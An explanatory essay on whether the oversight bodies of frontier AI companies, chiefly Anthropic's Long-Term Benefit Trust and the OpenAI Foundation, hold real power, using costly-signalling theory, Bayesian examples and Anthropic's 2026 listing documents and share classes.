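# How a frontier AI company or its oversight body can show that its governance is real

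## The oversight bodies and why outsiders doubt them

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need very large sums from investors, and several of them also warn that the technology they sell could do grave harm. Two of them, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), have each given an oversight body a say over the company. An oversight body is a trust, foundation, committee or board whose job is to check management in the interest of the company's mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), and OpenAI's is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

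Each company presents its oversight body as a safeguard for when profit conflicts with the mission. Outsiders have trouble judging that claim because a company would publish much the same announcement, with the same respected names and statement of purpose, whether its body was strong or decorative. Oversight is real if the body can change a decision that management and investors want, and nominal if it exists on paper but cannot do so. Legal documents show a body's formal power, but its power in practice depends on whether anyone would overrule it, ignore it or replace its members once it acted. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. Until then, a real body and a nominal one can behave alike for years.

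### What a board does, and what a public benefit corporation adds

A corporation's board of directors hires, supervises and can fire the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day with the other managers. In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors, may vote them out, and may sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty. Many directors also take part of their pay in shares. Anthropic observed, in the post that introduced the Trust, that all of these arrangements push directors towards the financial interests of stockholders.

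A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how a PBC differs from an ordinary company, in the full text of an agency story that La Nación carried. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors might have had to consider more than the price.

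The duty is loose, though, because benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit and the company has wide leeway in choosing the measure. PBC status also leaves the rights to elect directors and sue them with stockholders, and gives neither right to members of the public harmed by an AI system. Anthropic conceded this in 2023 and gave it as the reason for adding the Trust. There is also little experience with PBCs of this size. DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, written in the week of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, put the company's expected value at thirty times that of the next-largest listed PBC, the software maker Veeva Systems.

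An oversight body that elects directors has only indirect control over the decisions outsiders care about most. If Anthropic's management wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees' power to elect directors would not let them forbid the release. They could try to persuade the directors they had elected and, if that failed, replace them. The new directors would then have to win over a majority of the board and either instruct the chief executive or replace him, and the staff would have to go along. Each step would take time and give someone a chance to refuse.

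TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* reported in 2023 that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had gained all its board seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the October 2026 prospectus. Gadinis added that trustees who disagree with the directors may be unable to remove a majority of them.

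### The Trust as Anthropic designed it

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, although its investment documents had included a forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, since 2021. The design called for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which gives them the right to elect and remove certain directors. That right covered one of five board seats at first and was to extend to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic raised set amounts of money. The majority was due within four years regardless of fundraising. As part of the same changes, Anthropic created a board seat to represent the views of its newer investors.

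*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, is the fullest early account of the Trust's legal structure. The three served as Anthropic's outside counsel on the design, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which has no named beneficiaries. The trustees instead manage it for a stated aim, which mirrors the company's own. The company chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. They may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidences or to avoid clearly unreasonable effort. They also receive advance notice of certain actions that could materially alter the business, which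 gives them time to object but no power to block those actions.

The oddest part of the enforcement arrangement is that the parties who can sue the trustees for neglecting their task are the ones the trustees are supposed to check. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must hold that right. The Trust Agreement, the legal document that sets the Trust's powers, gives it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention nobody who could sue on the public's behalf.

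Anthropic has since changed much around the Trust, including the board's size and the founders' votes, but the Trust still works by choosing people and persuading them. In January 2026, Anthropic described the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership.

### The OpenAI Foundation, and the companies without such a body

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit subsidiary until 2025. In November 2023, that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Foundation kept the power to appoint every director of the company and, through its Safety and Security Committee, to veto safety-related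 decisions.

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power than the Trust. Its committee can veto a release without first electing any directors, and because the Foundation fills every seat on the company's board, it need not worry whether its appointees form a majority. Its weakness is that nearly all its own directors also sit on the company's board, so the people responsible for the company's growth also decide whether to restrain it. According to Gioino, Altman himself selected the current board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written on both companies with Idan Reiter, told her that these directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". He objects that the design places so little constraint on their successors, who may be less congenial and could hurt both investors and the mission. If he is right about both the current directors and their successors, OpenAI's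 oversight could be close to nominal now and become very real after a few changes of membership, without any change to its governing documents.

Such bodies are rare. Fried and Reiter count only three firms that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, and the third is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not among them. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Meta builds its models in-house, and xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, so safety decisions at all three ultimately rest with an ordinary corporate board and, behind it, founders who hold extra votes. Google reports regularly on its efforts to develop AI responsibly, but these reports give nobody outside the company a vote. SpaceX's 2026 stock market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab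 via 'Founder LLC'*. According to the same article, Meta resisted shareholder activists for years over children's safety before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Anthropic's founders have moved some way towards the same model of extra votes for founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the company's new share classes to those two men and to the New York Times.

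### The charge of powerlessness and Anthropic's defence

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, is still the sharpest statement of the doubt. He started from a stockholder override that Anthropic and its lawyers had disclosed, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the size of that majority or the Trust Agreement. He concluded from the public record that the Trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked.

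He made two further arguments, which differ in strength. The first is that the override can work even if nobody uses it. Trustees who expect to lose their powers if they defy the stockholders may decide not to defy them. Outsiders would then see no conflict between the Trust and the company, just as they would if the trustees agreed with every decision. This argument is hard to rebut, and it applies to any body that somebody else can abolish.

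The other argument is that Anthropic would lose very little by publishing the agreement, or just the percentages, unless the terms were weak, so its failure to publish suggests that they are. This is some evidence, but private companies keep many agreements with investors confidential out of habit or on legal advice, and a company with respectable terms might have done the same. Stein-Perlman himself conceded that other groups should perhaps have power over the Trust, and he said that a published opinion from an auditor who had read the agreement might be enough.

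Anthropic has since addressed part of his complaint. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, discloses who elects which directors and which shares vote on what. The filing did not end the suspicion that the Trust is weak. Stein-Perlman had worried about investors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He added that the Trust looks like a body for general good governance, not for AI safety.

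Anthropic's case for the design begins with externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who had no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI company over how its products affect them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expects AI to affect the public more than any earlier technology has, at a time when the law has not caught up. PBC status allows directors to consider those effects but gives them no incentive to do so. The Trust, which Anthropic calls "a different kind of stockholder", is meant to provide that incentive by having trustees with no money at stake elect directors.

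The company expects the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events and does not claim that the Trust will steer it. One example it gives is making sure that leaders have reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic risk before racing to market. In most everyday decisions, the company holds, safety and commercial success support each other, since research on frontier models takes money. It also calls the Trust an experiment that it is not yet ready to recommend to others, and it defends the override on that ground. It argues that a new structure is rarely right at the first attempt, so somebody must be able to repair it, and that the majority needed for a repair rises as the Trust's power grows.

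This is a fair reason for having some way to amend the Trust, but a weaker one for letting stockholders do it alone, since the Trust exists to balance their interests. Fried defends letting stockholders do so. He told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will push in their own preferred direction but stop short of ruin, which is why he thinks Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's. Fried and Stein-Perlman both expect the prospect of removal to restrain trustees, but they disagree about whether restraint is desirable at the critical moment.

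### Who is listening, and who is speaking

That disagreement matters in practice because companies describe their governance to several audiences at once. During the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients frantically asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. His answer would have reassured a bank that had built its software on Claude, but someone who wants a body able to act against a chief executive it distrusts would have heard an admission that Anthropic lacked one. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, was less certain and told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat.

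The Trust's power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board should reassure the public, but it has also removed a protection investors normally rely on. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent committee for nominating directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

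Investors as a group have not seemed very worried. DT Next reports that Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and few of them asked about governance. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, did worry, mainly that the founders' votes leave them accountable to themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The shares still rose more than 34% on their first day. The price alone doesn't show what buyers believed about the Trust. They may have thought that it will never cost anyone money, that a clash was remote, or that caution is profitable in the long run.

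Staff and regulators look for different things. Employees see how management treats an inconvenient safety finding, so a polished description of the Trust will persuade them less than it persuades a newspaper reader, and some at Anthropic have themselves called for slower training of new models. If Mowshowitz is right, their votes also help decide whether the founders can overrule the trustees. Regulators can impose conditions. State attorneys general, for example, require the OpenAI Foundation to focus on safety and security, which gives its mandate backing that a press release could not. Even that requirement may be loosened, since Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure hamper a stock market listing.

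Who sends the message matters just as much. A company can publish documents and sign contracts. Founders can give up votes or money. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which is evidence about their motives but not much evidence about the trustees' power. The oversight body as a whole can appoint a director or refuse to endorse a decision, and a single member can resign or speak in public. The company and its founders are the easiest to hear and have the most obvious interest in sounding restrained. The trustees often reach the public through the company. For example, when the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, welcomed a new trustee in January 2026, his words appeared in an announcement on Anthropic's website.

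On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a chief executive who did not could have written the same sentence just as easily.

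## What makes an action evidence of real power

Amodei gave up nothing by making his promise on the day of the listing. Economists' standard account of when an action is better evidence than a statement goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which dealt with employers and job applicants. Political scientists later applied the same reasoning to governments that need others to believe their threats and promises. It also fits oversight bodies, with some adjustments.

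### Spence's condition

An employer cannot see how able an applicant is before hiring, and every applicant has a reason to claim ability. Spence therefore looked at things that applicants can change about themselves by spending money, time or effort, with education as his main example. In his example, education doesn't make anyone better at the job, but it can still help the employer tell applicants apart, provided that able applicants have to spend less on it than less able ones do.

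In his numerical example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker 2. An amount of education y costs the less able worker y and the able worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some threshold y\* and 1 to everybody else. Pay changes only at the threshold, so each applicant chooses either no education or exactly y\*. The less able worker chooses none if 1 is more than 2 − y\*, so y\* must be above 1. The able worker chooses y\* if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1, so y\* must be below 2. With a threshold of 1.5, for instance, studying would leave the less able worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and the able worker with 1.25 instead of 1. Only able workers study, and the employer keeps the pay scale because the educated workers it hires turn out to be able.

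An AI company that wants outsiders to believe in its oversight body is in the applicant's position. Let B be what the company gains if they believe it, for example through cheaper capital, friendlier regulators and staff who would otherwise leave. Let c_R be the cost of some action to a company whose oversight is real, and c_N the cost of the same action to a company whose oversight is nominal. Each company acts if the action costs no more than the belief is worth, so the action separates the two only if

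c_R ≤ B < c_N

In Spence's example B is 1, the gap between the two wages, and the costs are y\*/2 and y\*.

Suppose it is worth $300 million to a company for outsiders to believe its oversight is real, and the company considers signing a contract that forbids it to release any model its oversight body objects to. If the body has real power, the company already holds back such models, so the contract costs it perhaps $50 million in legal work and lost flexibility. If the body has power only on paper, the company would otherwise have released those models and sold access to them, so the contract costs it $700 million. Only a company with real oversight would sign, so a signature is evidence that the oversight is real.

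Now suppose that the company instead gives $200 million to university research on AI safety. The gift costs four times what the contract cost the company that signed it, and it would attract more favorable press. But it costs $200 million whether the oversight is real or nominal. Both companies would give that much to gain $300 million, and neither would give $400 million. A gift of any size therefore fails to show that oversight is real, because only an action that costs the two companies different amounts can distinguish them.

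The value of B matters too. If a coming stock market listing raised B to $800 million, the company with nominal oversight would also sign the contract and accept the $700 million loss. The same action is therefore weaker evidence when a company's reputation is worth more to it. Companies often make their most impressive commitments at such times.

### Credentials that everyone acquires

Spence also concluded that a job requirement can persist indefinitely without giving employers any information about applicants. If employers pay less to anyone without a certain educational credential, and the credential is easy enough to get, able and less able applicants all acquire it. Advisory boards and ethics committees could easily become uninformative in the same way. Once investors and journalists expect a frontier company to have one, not having one looks bad, so every company sets one up.

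Ratings can reward a company for having an oversight body even if that body has no real power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, gave Anthropic 75% on whether it had governing bodies outside the board that oversee decisions. The score was based on passages in Anthropic's policy at the time, which said management would share a decision to deploy a model with the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, and would consult the Trust on changes to the policy. The score is a reasonable measure of what the policy contained. But a company with a purely nominal body could follow those passages exactly, since telling trustees about a decision does not let them change it.

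Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, used the term "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. She also warned that a signal can lose its meaning once companies know what reward it brings. She proposed looking well beyond official statements, because anything a company visibly does or fails to do may be informative, whether or not the company meant it as a message.

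A missing signal can also mislead. Spence imagined a case where applicants could buy only one or three units of education. One unit costs too little to deter less able workers, and three units cost an able worker 1.5 for a gain of 1, so nobody buys any and able workers can't distinguish themselves. A company might likewise have to choose between a press release that anyone could issue and a permanent transfer of control that would scare off its investors. If it chooses the press release, its oversight could still be real. This weakens Stein-Perlman's inference from Anthropic's failure to publish the Trust Agreement, but only somewhat, because publishing a few percentages is a much smaller step than handing over control.

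### Four ways to bear a cost

The contract and the research gift differ in two ways besides price. The company pays for the gift at once, while most of the contract's cost comes later and depends on what the company then wants to do. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signals by these two differences. Quek was writing about states that threaten war. Earlier work in his field had recognised only sunk costs and tying hands, but he pointed out that two yes-or-no properties must give four combinations. The governance examples in the table are invented.

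| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on whether it keeps its word? | Governance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | An irrevocable gift that pays for the oversight body's own lawyers |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A contract with a large penalty for releasing a model over the body's objection |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A ten-year undertaking to pay for a yearly outside audit of the body |
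| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit that a third party returns after five years if the company has obeyed the body |

A sunk cost may reveal what sort of company is willing to pay it, but it gives the company no new reason to behave well afterwards, because the money is gone either way. Few real cases involve only one kind of cost. The gift in the table is a sunk cost, but trustees with their own lawyers are also harder to ignore. Quek's example of a mixed case is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where the United States sinks the cost of construction and then pays for maintenance in installments.

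Tying hands is attractive to an honest company because it faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. But somebody must notice a breach and impose the penalty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it may also score zero. Even so, a promise doesn't tie a company's hands if outsiders can't tell whether it was kept, because the company can break it without penalty.

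The weakness of installment costs is that the company may stop paying them. An annual budget for the trustees' staff is not very persuasive if management can cut it after an unwelcome report. Quek noted that such installments need something to back them, like a penalty for stopping.

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's examples come from preparations for war. A state that has already built bomb shelters would suffer less in a future war, so its threat to fight becomes easier to believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) adapted the idea to promises of restraint, suggesting that a state could place assets in escrow, recover them if it kept its promise and forfeit them if it did not. The deposit in the table works the same way. Unlike a public promise, it does not depend on anyone being angry enough to punish the company.

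Quek then tested how the four kinds of cost affect how credible people find a threat. He recruited 1,707 American adults online and had each read about a fictional country that threatens war over a disputed territory. The signal that accompanied the threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk costs, tied hands and installments made the threat more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when it was low.

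The study measured what persuades people, which may differ from what should persuade them. Its participants also judged threats between imaginary countries, which are quite different from a company's promise to obey its trustees. If the result also applies to companies, a company could gain some trust with a small refundable deposit, even one it would willingly forfeit to make a profitable release.

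### From states to AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), long-running verification of AI systems (installment costs) and investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret (reducible costs). Two of its three case studies concern governments. The third covers how companies release language models and treats Anthropic's early delay in releasing its chatbot Claude as an installment cost.

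CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warned that some signals are unintended, and that companies may think of costs differently from governments. An outsider therefore has to estimate c_R and c_N as the company would. For example, publishing a governance agreement looks almost free from outside, but a general counsel who expects lawsuits over its wording may regard it as expensive.

A dispute over the report also illustrates how much a company may value its reputation for safety. Helen Toner, one of the report's co-authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to Fortune (2024), she said that the report enraged Altman because it presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, and that he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and Toner had helped to dismiss Altman, so she is a party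 to the dispute. If her account is right, an unflattering comparison in a policy report was enough to make Altman try to remove a director. That suggests B is large, which gives a company with nominal oversight more reason to bear the expense of imitating real oversight.

### Removing an option altogether

Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. This is harder than making a company's promise credible. They found costly signals inadequate, for reasons that also apply to companies, though less strongly.

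An untrustworthy sender may gain more from being trusted than a trustworthy one. A state that plans to exploit its superiority later badly needs its rivals to leave it alone until then, so it will match any sunk or installment cost that a restrained state would accept. Spence's condition, as written above, may be too generous in assuming that B is the same for both companies. A company with nominal oversight that passes for real enjoys the public's trust and also keeps its freedom to release whatever it likes. If being believed is worth more to that company, a higher cost is needed to deter it from taking the action.

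Patell and Guest call another difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look small compared with what the sender could gain once it is much more powerful. Suppose a company has deposited $500 million that it would forfeit by releasing a model. It will think hard before doing so if the release is worth $300 million, but not if it is worth $5 billion. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in charge change or come to want different things. A signal sent by one group of directors in 2026 is weak evidence about what another group will want in 2031.

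Their alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it very hard or impossible for the sender to break its word. A state might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, or that would refuse to use them whoever gave the order. For a company, the equivalent might be a technical lock that kept a new model off its servers until the trustees entered a key that only they held. A rich enough company can pay a penalty for defying the trustees, but the lock would stop management from going ahead however much it was willing to pay. Outsiders would therefore not need to know management's motives.

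Such guarantees are difficult to make and to check. Patell and Guest regard them as speculative even for states, because nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and because rivals would have to verify both that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Outsiders judging a company would similarly have to confirm that the trustees held the only key, and that no side agreement allowed somebody else to replace the trustees and take it. Patell and Guest also worry that a mechanism able to make good principles permanent could do the same for bad ones, which is close to Anthropic's reason for letting stockholders amend the Trust. In practice, most legal restraints on companies are difficult but not impossible to undo, and how difficult depends on who has to agree.

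### How far one observation should move an outsider

Spence's condition sorts actions by whether they separate companies with real oversight from those with nominal oversight. Evidence rarely separates the two completely, because a few companies with nominal oversight will do almost anything that companies with real oversight do. An outsider therefore needs to know how much more often an observation occurs when oversight is real. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if oversight is real by its probability if oversight is nominal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the old odds that oversight is real by this ratio to get the new odds.

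In this example, which uses invented numbers, an outsider at first thinks a company's oversight has a 30% chance of being real. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would have real oversight and 700 would have nominal oversight.

Suppose a company appoints a widely respected person to its oversight body. Respected people accept seats on weak bodies too, so assume that 90% of companies with real oversight would manage such an appointment, and 70% of those with nominal oversight. If 300 companies have real oversight and 700 have nominal oversight, 270 of the first group and 490 of the second would make the appointment. Real oversight would then be present in 270 of 760 cases, or about 36%, compared with 30% before the appointment. The likelihood ratio is only 1.3, so an outsider learns very little from the appointment, even though it was probably well reported.

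Suppose instead that the body publishes a veto of something management wanted to do. Perhaps 20% of real bodies would do this in a given period, against 2% of nominal ones. Then 60 companies with real oversight and 14 with nominal oversight would publish a veto, and the outsider's estimate would rise from 30% to about 81%. A veto is strong evidence because it comes close to demonstrating the body's power directly. Spence's employer relies on education only because he cannot watch applicants work before he hires them, whereas an outsider who sees a veto take effect has watched the body use its power.

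If no veto comes, the estimate falls only to about 26%, because 80% of the real bodies would also have stayed quiet. This assumes that even a real body seldom has cause for a public veto. Silence would lower the estimate much more if the company had just done something that any real body should have stopped.

The veto result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If companies learned that vetoes impress people and began staging them over trivial matters, the share of nominal bodies that had issued one might rise to 10%. The same announcement would then raise the estimate to about 46% instead of 81%. An outsider should therefore ask what management lost through a veto before giving it much weight.

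Adding up weak evidence can overstate its strength. Five respected appointments, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise the estimate from 30% to about 60% if each were independent evidence. But if the same company chose all five people out of the same wish to look respectable, an outsider learns hardly anything more from the last four.

### Obedience that leaves no trace

Even a powerful board of trustees might never issue a veto. Managers who know that the trustees would block a release, and could enforce that decision, have little reason to propose it. They will drop the plan or change it until the trustees have no objection. The minutes will then show a series of approvals, as they would at a company whose trustees cannot refuse.

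The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of power. A moderately strong body may issue more vetoes than a very strong one, because managers think it is worth testing. Stein-Perlman describes the same process in reverse when discussing the stockholder override. An outsider who sees years without conflict cannot tell whether managers are deferring to trustees, trustees are deferring to stockholders, or everyone agrees.

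Spence described a similar problem in his model of the job market. If nobody acquires a certain level of education, employers never see evidence against their beliefs about people who have it, so they can hold those beliefs indefinitely. Likewise, as long as trustees and management don't clash, neither the company nor a sceptic will see their belief about who would win tested.

When management anticipates an oversight body's objections, the evidence appears before the final decision. Suppose that management circulates a plan to release a model in April, the trustees question the safety tests in March, and the release moves to July after further testing. The trustees vetoed nothing, but dated drafts would show that the plan changed after they spoke. The engineers may have asked for the same delay, so the evidence would be stronger if the record showed that management had resisted it. Companies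 rarely publish such drafts, and outsiders usually learn of them only through an inspector or a former employee. Without them, a record without vetoes is weak evidence either way, because a company whose oversight body has no real power can also claim that the body has hidden influence.

### Good intentions and independent power

The founders of a company may mean everything they say about its mission and still leave its oversight body weak. They may trust their own judgement more than that of part-time trustees, or they may have decided, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, never to risk the same. Such founders might bind themselves by giving away their wealth or staking their reputations on public promises, without giving the trustees any means of stopping them.

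Sacrifices by Anthropic's founders would be real evidence about the founders, but not about the trustees' power over them. Spence remarked that the difficulty of earning a credential may depend on one kind of ability and not another, so a credential can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, the founders' charitable pledge is easier to make for people who care little about money, so it helps to distinguish them from people who care a great deal. But it is just as hard for the founders to make whether or not the trustees could ever overrule them. The Founder LLC, through which the founders are to hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, has the same limitation. It may protect the mission from impatient investors for as long as the founders believe in that mission, but it gives the trustees no way to resist the founders.

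Founders' sincerity is indirect evidence that an oversight body has power, because sincere founders are probably more likely to create a real one. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of sincere founders do so, compared with 20% of other founders, and that half of all founders are sincere. An outsider who knew nothing about a company would put the chance of real oversight at 30%. Proof that its founders were sincere would raise that to 40%, and further evidence of their sincerity could not raise it higher.

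Many statements in favour of oversight are evidence only of intentions. Amodei, for instance, has argued that AI companies should have more separation of power than private firms typically have, and Fudan University notes that he pointed to the Trust when he did so. A chief executive who argues for limits on his own power deserves some credit, but his argument does not show that the limits would hold if he changed his mind.

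Intentions matter more for some purposes. A customer who wants to know how Anthropic will behave next year may learn more from the character of its present leaders than from the Trust's legal powers, and CSET's report, as its title suggests, is mainly about how governments can read intentions. But the case for an oversight body rests on what happens when intentions fail or the people change. Outsiders can test a piece of evidence by imagining that the present founders have left and their successors care only about profit. A pledge to give away the founders' wealth would then restrain nobody at the company, while a lock to which only the trustees held the key would still work.

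Power can also exist where good intentions are in doubt. The conditions that state attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring apply whether or not its managers welcome them. An outsider learns most about a body's power from cases where management clearly wanted something else, because when managers and trustees agree, an outsider can't tell who would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

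## Legal terms the company cannot undo alone

Legal documents can provide some evidence that a company's governance is real before anyone disagrees, because they set out who may overrule whom. The evidence is stronger when the documents are harder to change. Management can revise a safety policy whenever it likes, but some charter provisions can change only with the votes of people who have reasons to refuse.

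### What a company gives up with each term

Suppose a company's trustees have the power to block the release of a model, and they block one that management and most investors want. Management could try to persuade the trustees, replace them, or amend the document that gives them this power. Whether either of the last two works depends on who is allowed to make the change, how large a majority they need, how long they must wait, who else must consent, and who can sue if they break the rules.

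If the company's own board can make the change, the company has given up almost nothing. Requiring stockholders' approval makes the change somewhat slower and less private for management, but it protects the trustees only when stockholders and management disagree, and in this example they agree.

A larger majority is harder to assemble, but outsiders can't judge how hard unless they know which shares count towards it. If investors who own 20 of every 100 shares have no vote, a 75% majority takes only 60 of those 100 shares. A high threshold also makes a badly designed structure harder to repair. This drawback applies to every company, but one that expects to overrule its trustees also risks failing to get the votes.

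A company that never means to overrule its trustees over a release loses little by agreeing that any change to the trustees' powers will take effect only after six months. A company that does mean to overrule them would lose six months of sales while its rivals bring out new models. In Spence's condition, the first company's cost (c_R) is small and the second's (c_N) is large, so agreeing to the delay is good evidence that oversight is real.

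The strongest protection is a rule that nobody can change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent, but it is also the riskiest to grant. Even founders who want real oversight may fear being stuck with trustees who turn out to be foolish or come under one faction's influence, so refusing this term is only weak evidence of bad faith. Requiring the consent of a regulator or a court is less risky, because a neutral party could still approve a sensible change.

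These terms matter little if nobody can enforce them. A company gives up little by letting itself and its stockholders sue, because they will seldom go to court to make trustees stricter. Letting outsiders sue is a much bigger concession, because some of them will use that right to pursue other grievances.

### Anthropic's override before the listing

Before 2026, outsiders knew that the override existed but not how large a majority it required. They also knew that the company and long-standing stockholders could enforce the Trust Agreement, but that right gives the public limited protection. The Trust's purpose mirrors that of the company, which also has to make money, so a stockholder might sue the trustees for being too strict as readily as for being too lax.

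Anthropic also stated that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars in it, held no voting shares. That answered the simplest worry, that the two companies might vote the Trust away. But it also meant that anyone else needed fewer shares to override the Trust. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts each stake at more than $100 billion at the listing price, which valued the whole company at about $1.1 trillion. Together the two stakes made up nearly a fifth of the company.

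Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware makes public, gave the most useful clue to where the override is written. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined the version in force in early October 2026, shortly before the company filed for its listing. It contained no provision for other stockholders to override the Trust. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and of supermajorities of several classes of shares. Loops concluded that the override must be in the Trust Agreement, which was still confidential.

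If that is right, the public certificate protects the Trust much less than an outsider who read only that document would think. The certificate requires the Trust's consent, but the Trust Agreement determines who can give it. If the agreement lets stockholders replace or instruct the trustees, stockholders can obtain that consent even if the current trustees would refuse it.

Loops also noted that an older version of the certificate required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors to approve certain matters listed in a confidential agreement. The newer version dropped this rule. Outsiders could see the change because the certificate is public, but they could not find out whether the Trust Agreement had also changed in the same period.

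### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The amendment added third-quarter figures and new text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic set a price range on 10 November and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November. They began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Anthropic called its structure "novel" on the prospectus cover and divided its stock into five classes.

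| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General stockholder matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which has a single share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
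| F | Founder LLC, which has a single share | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

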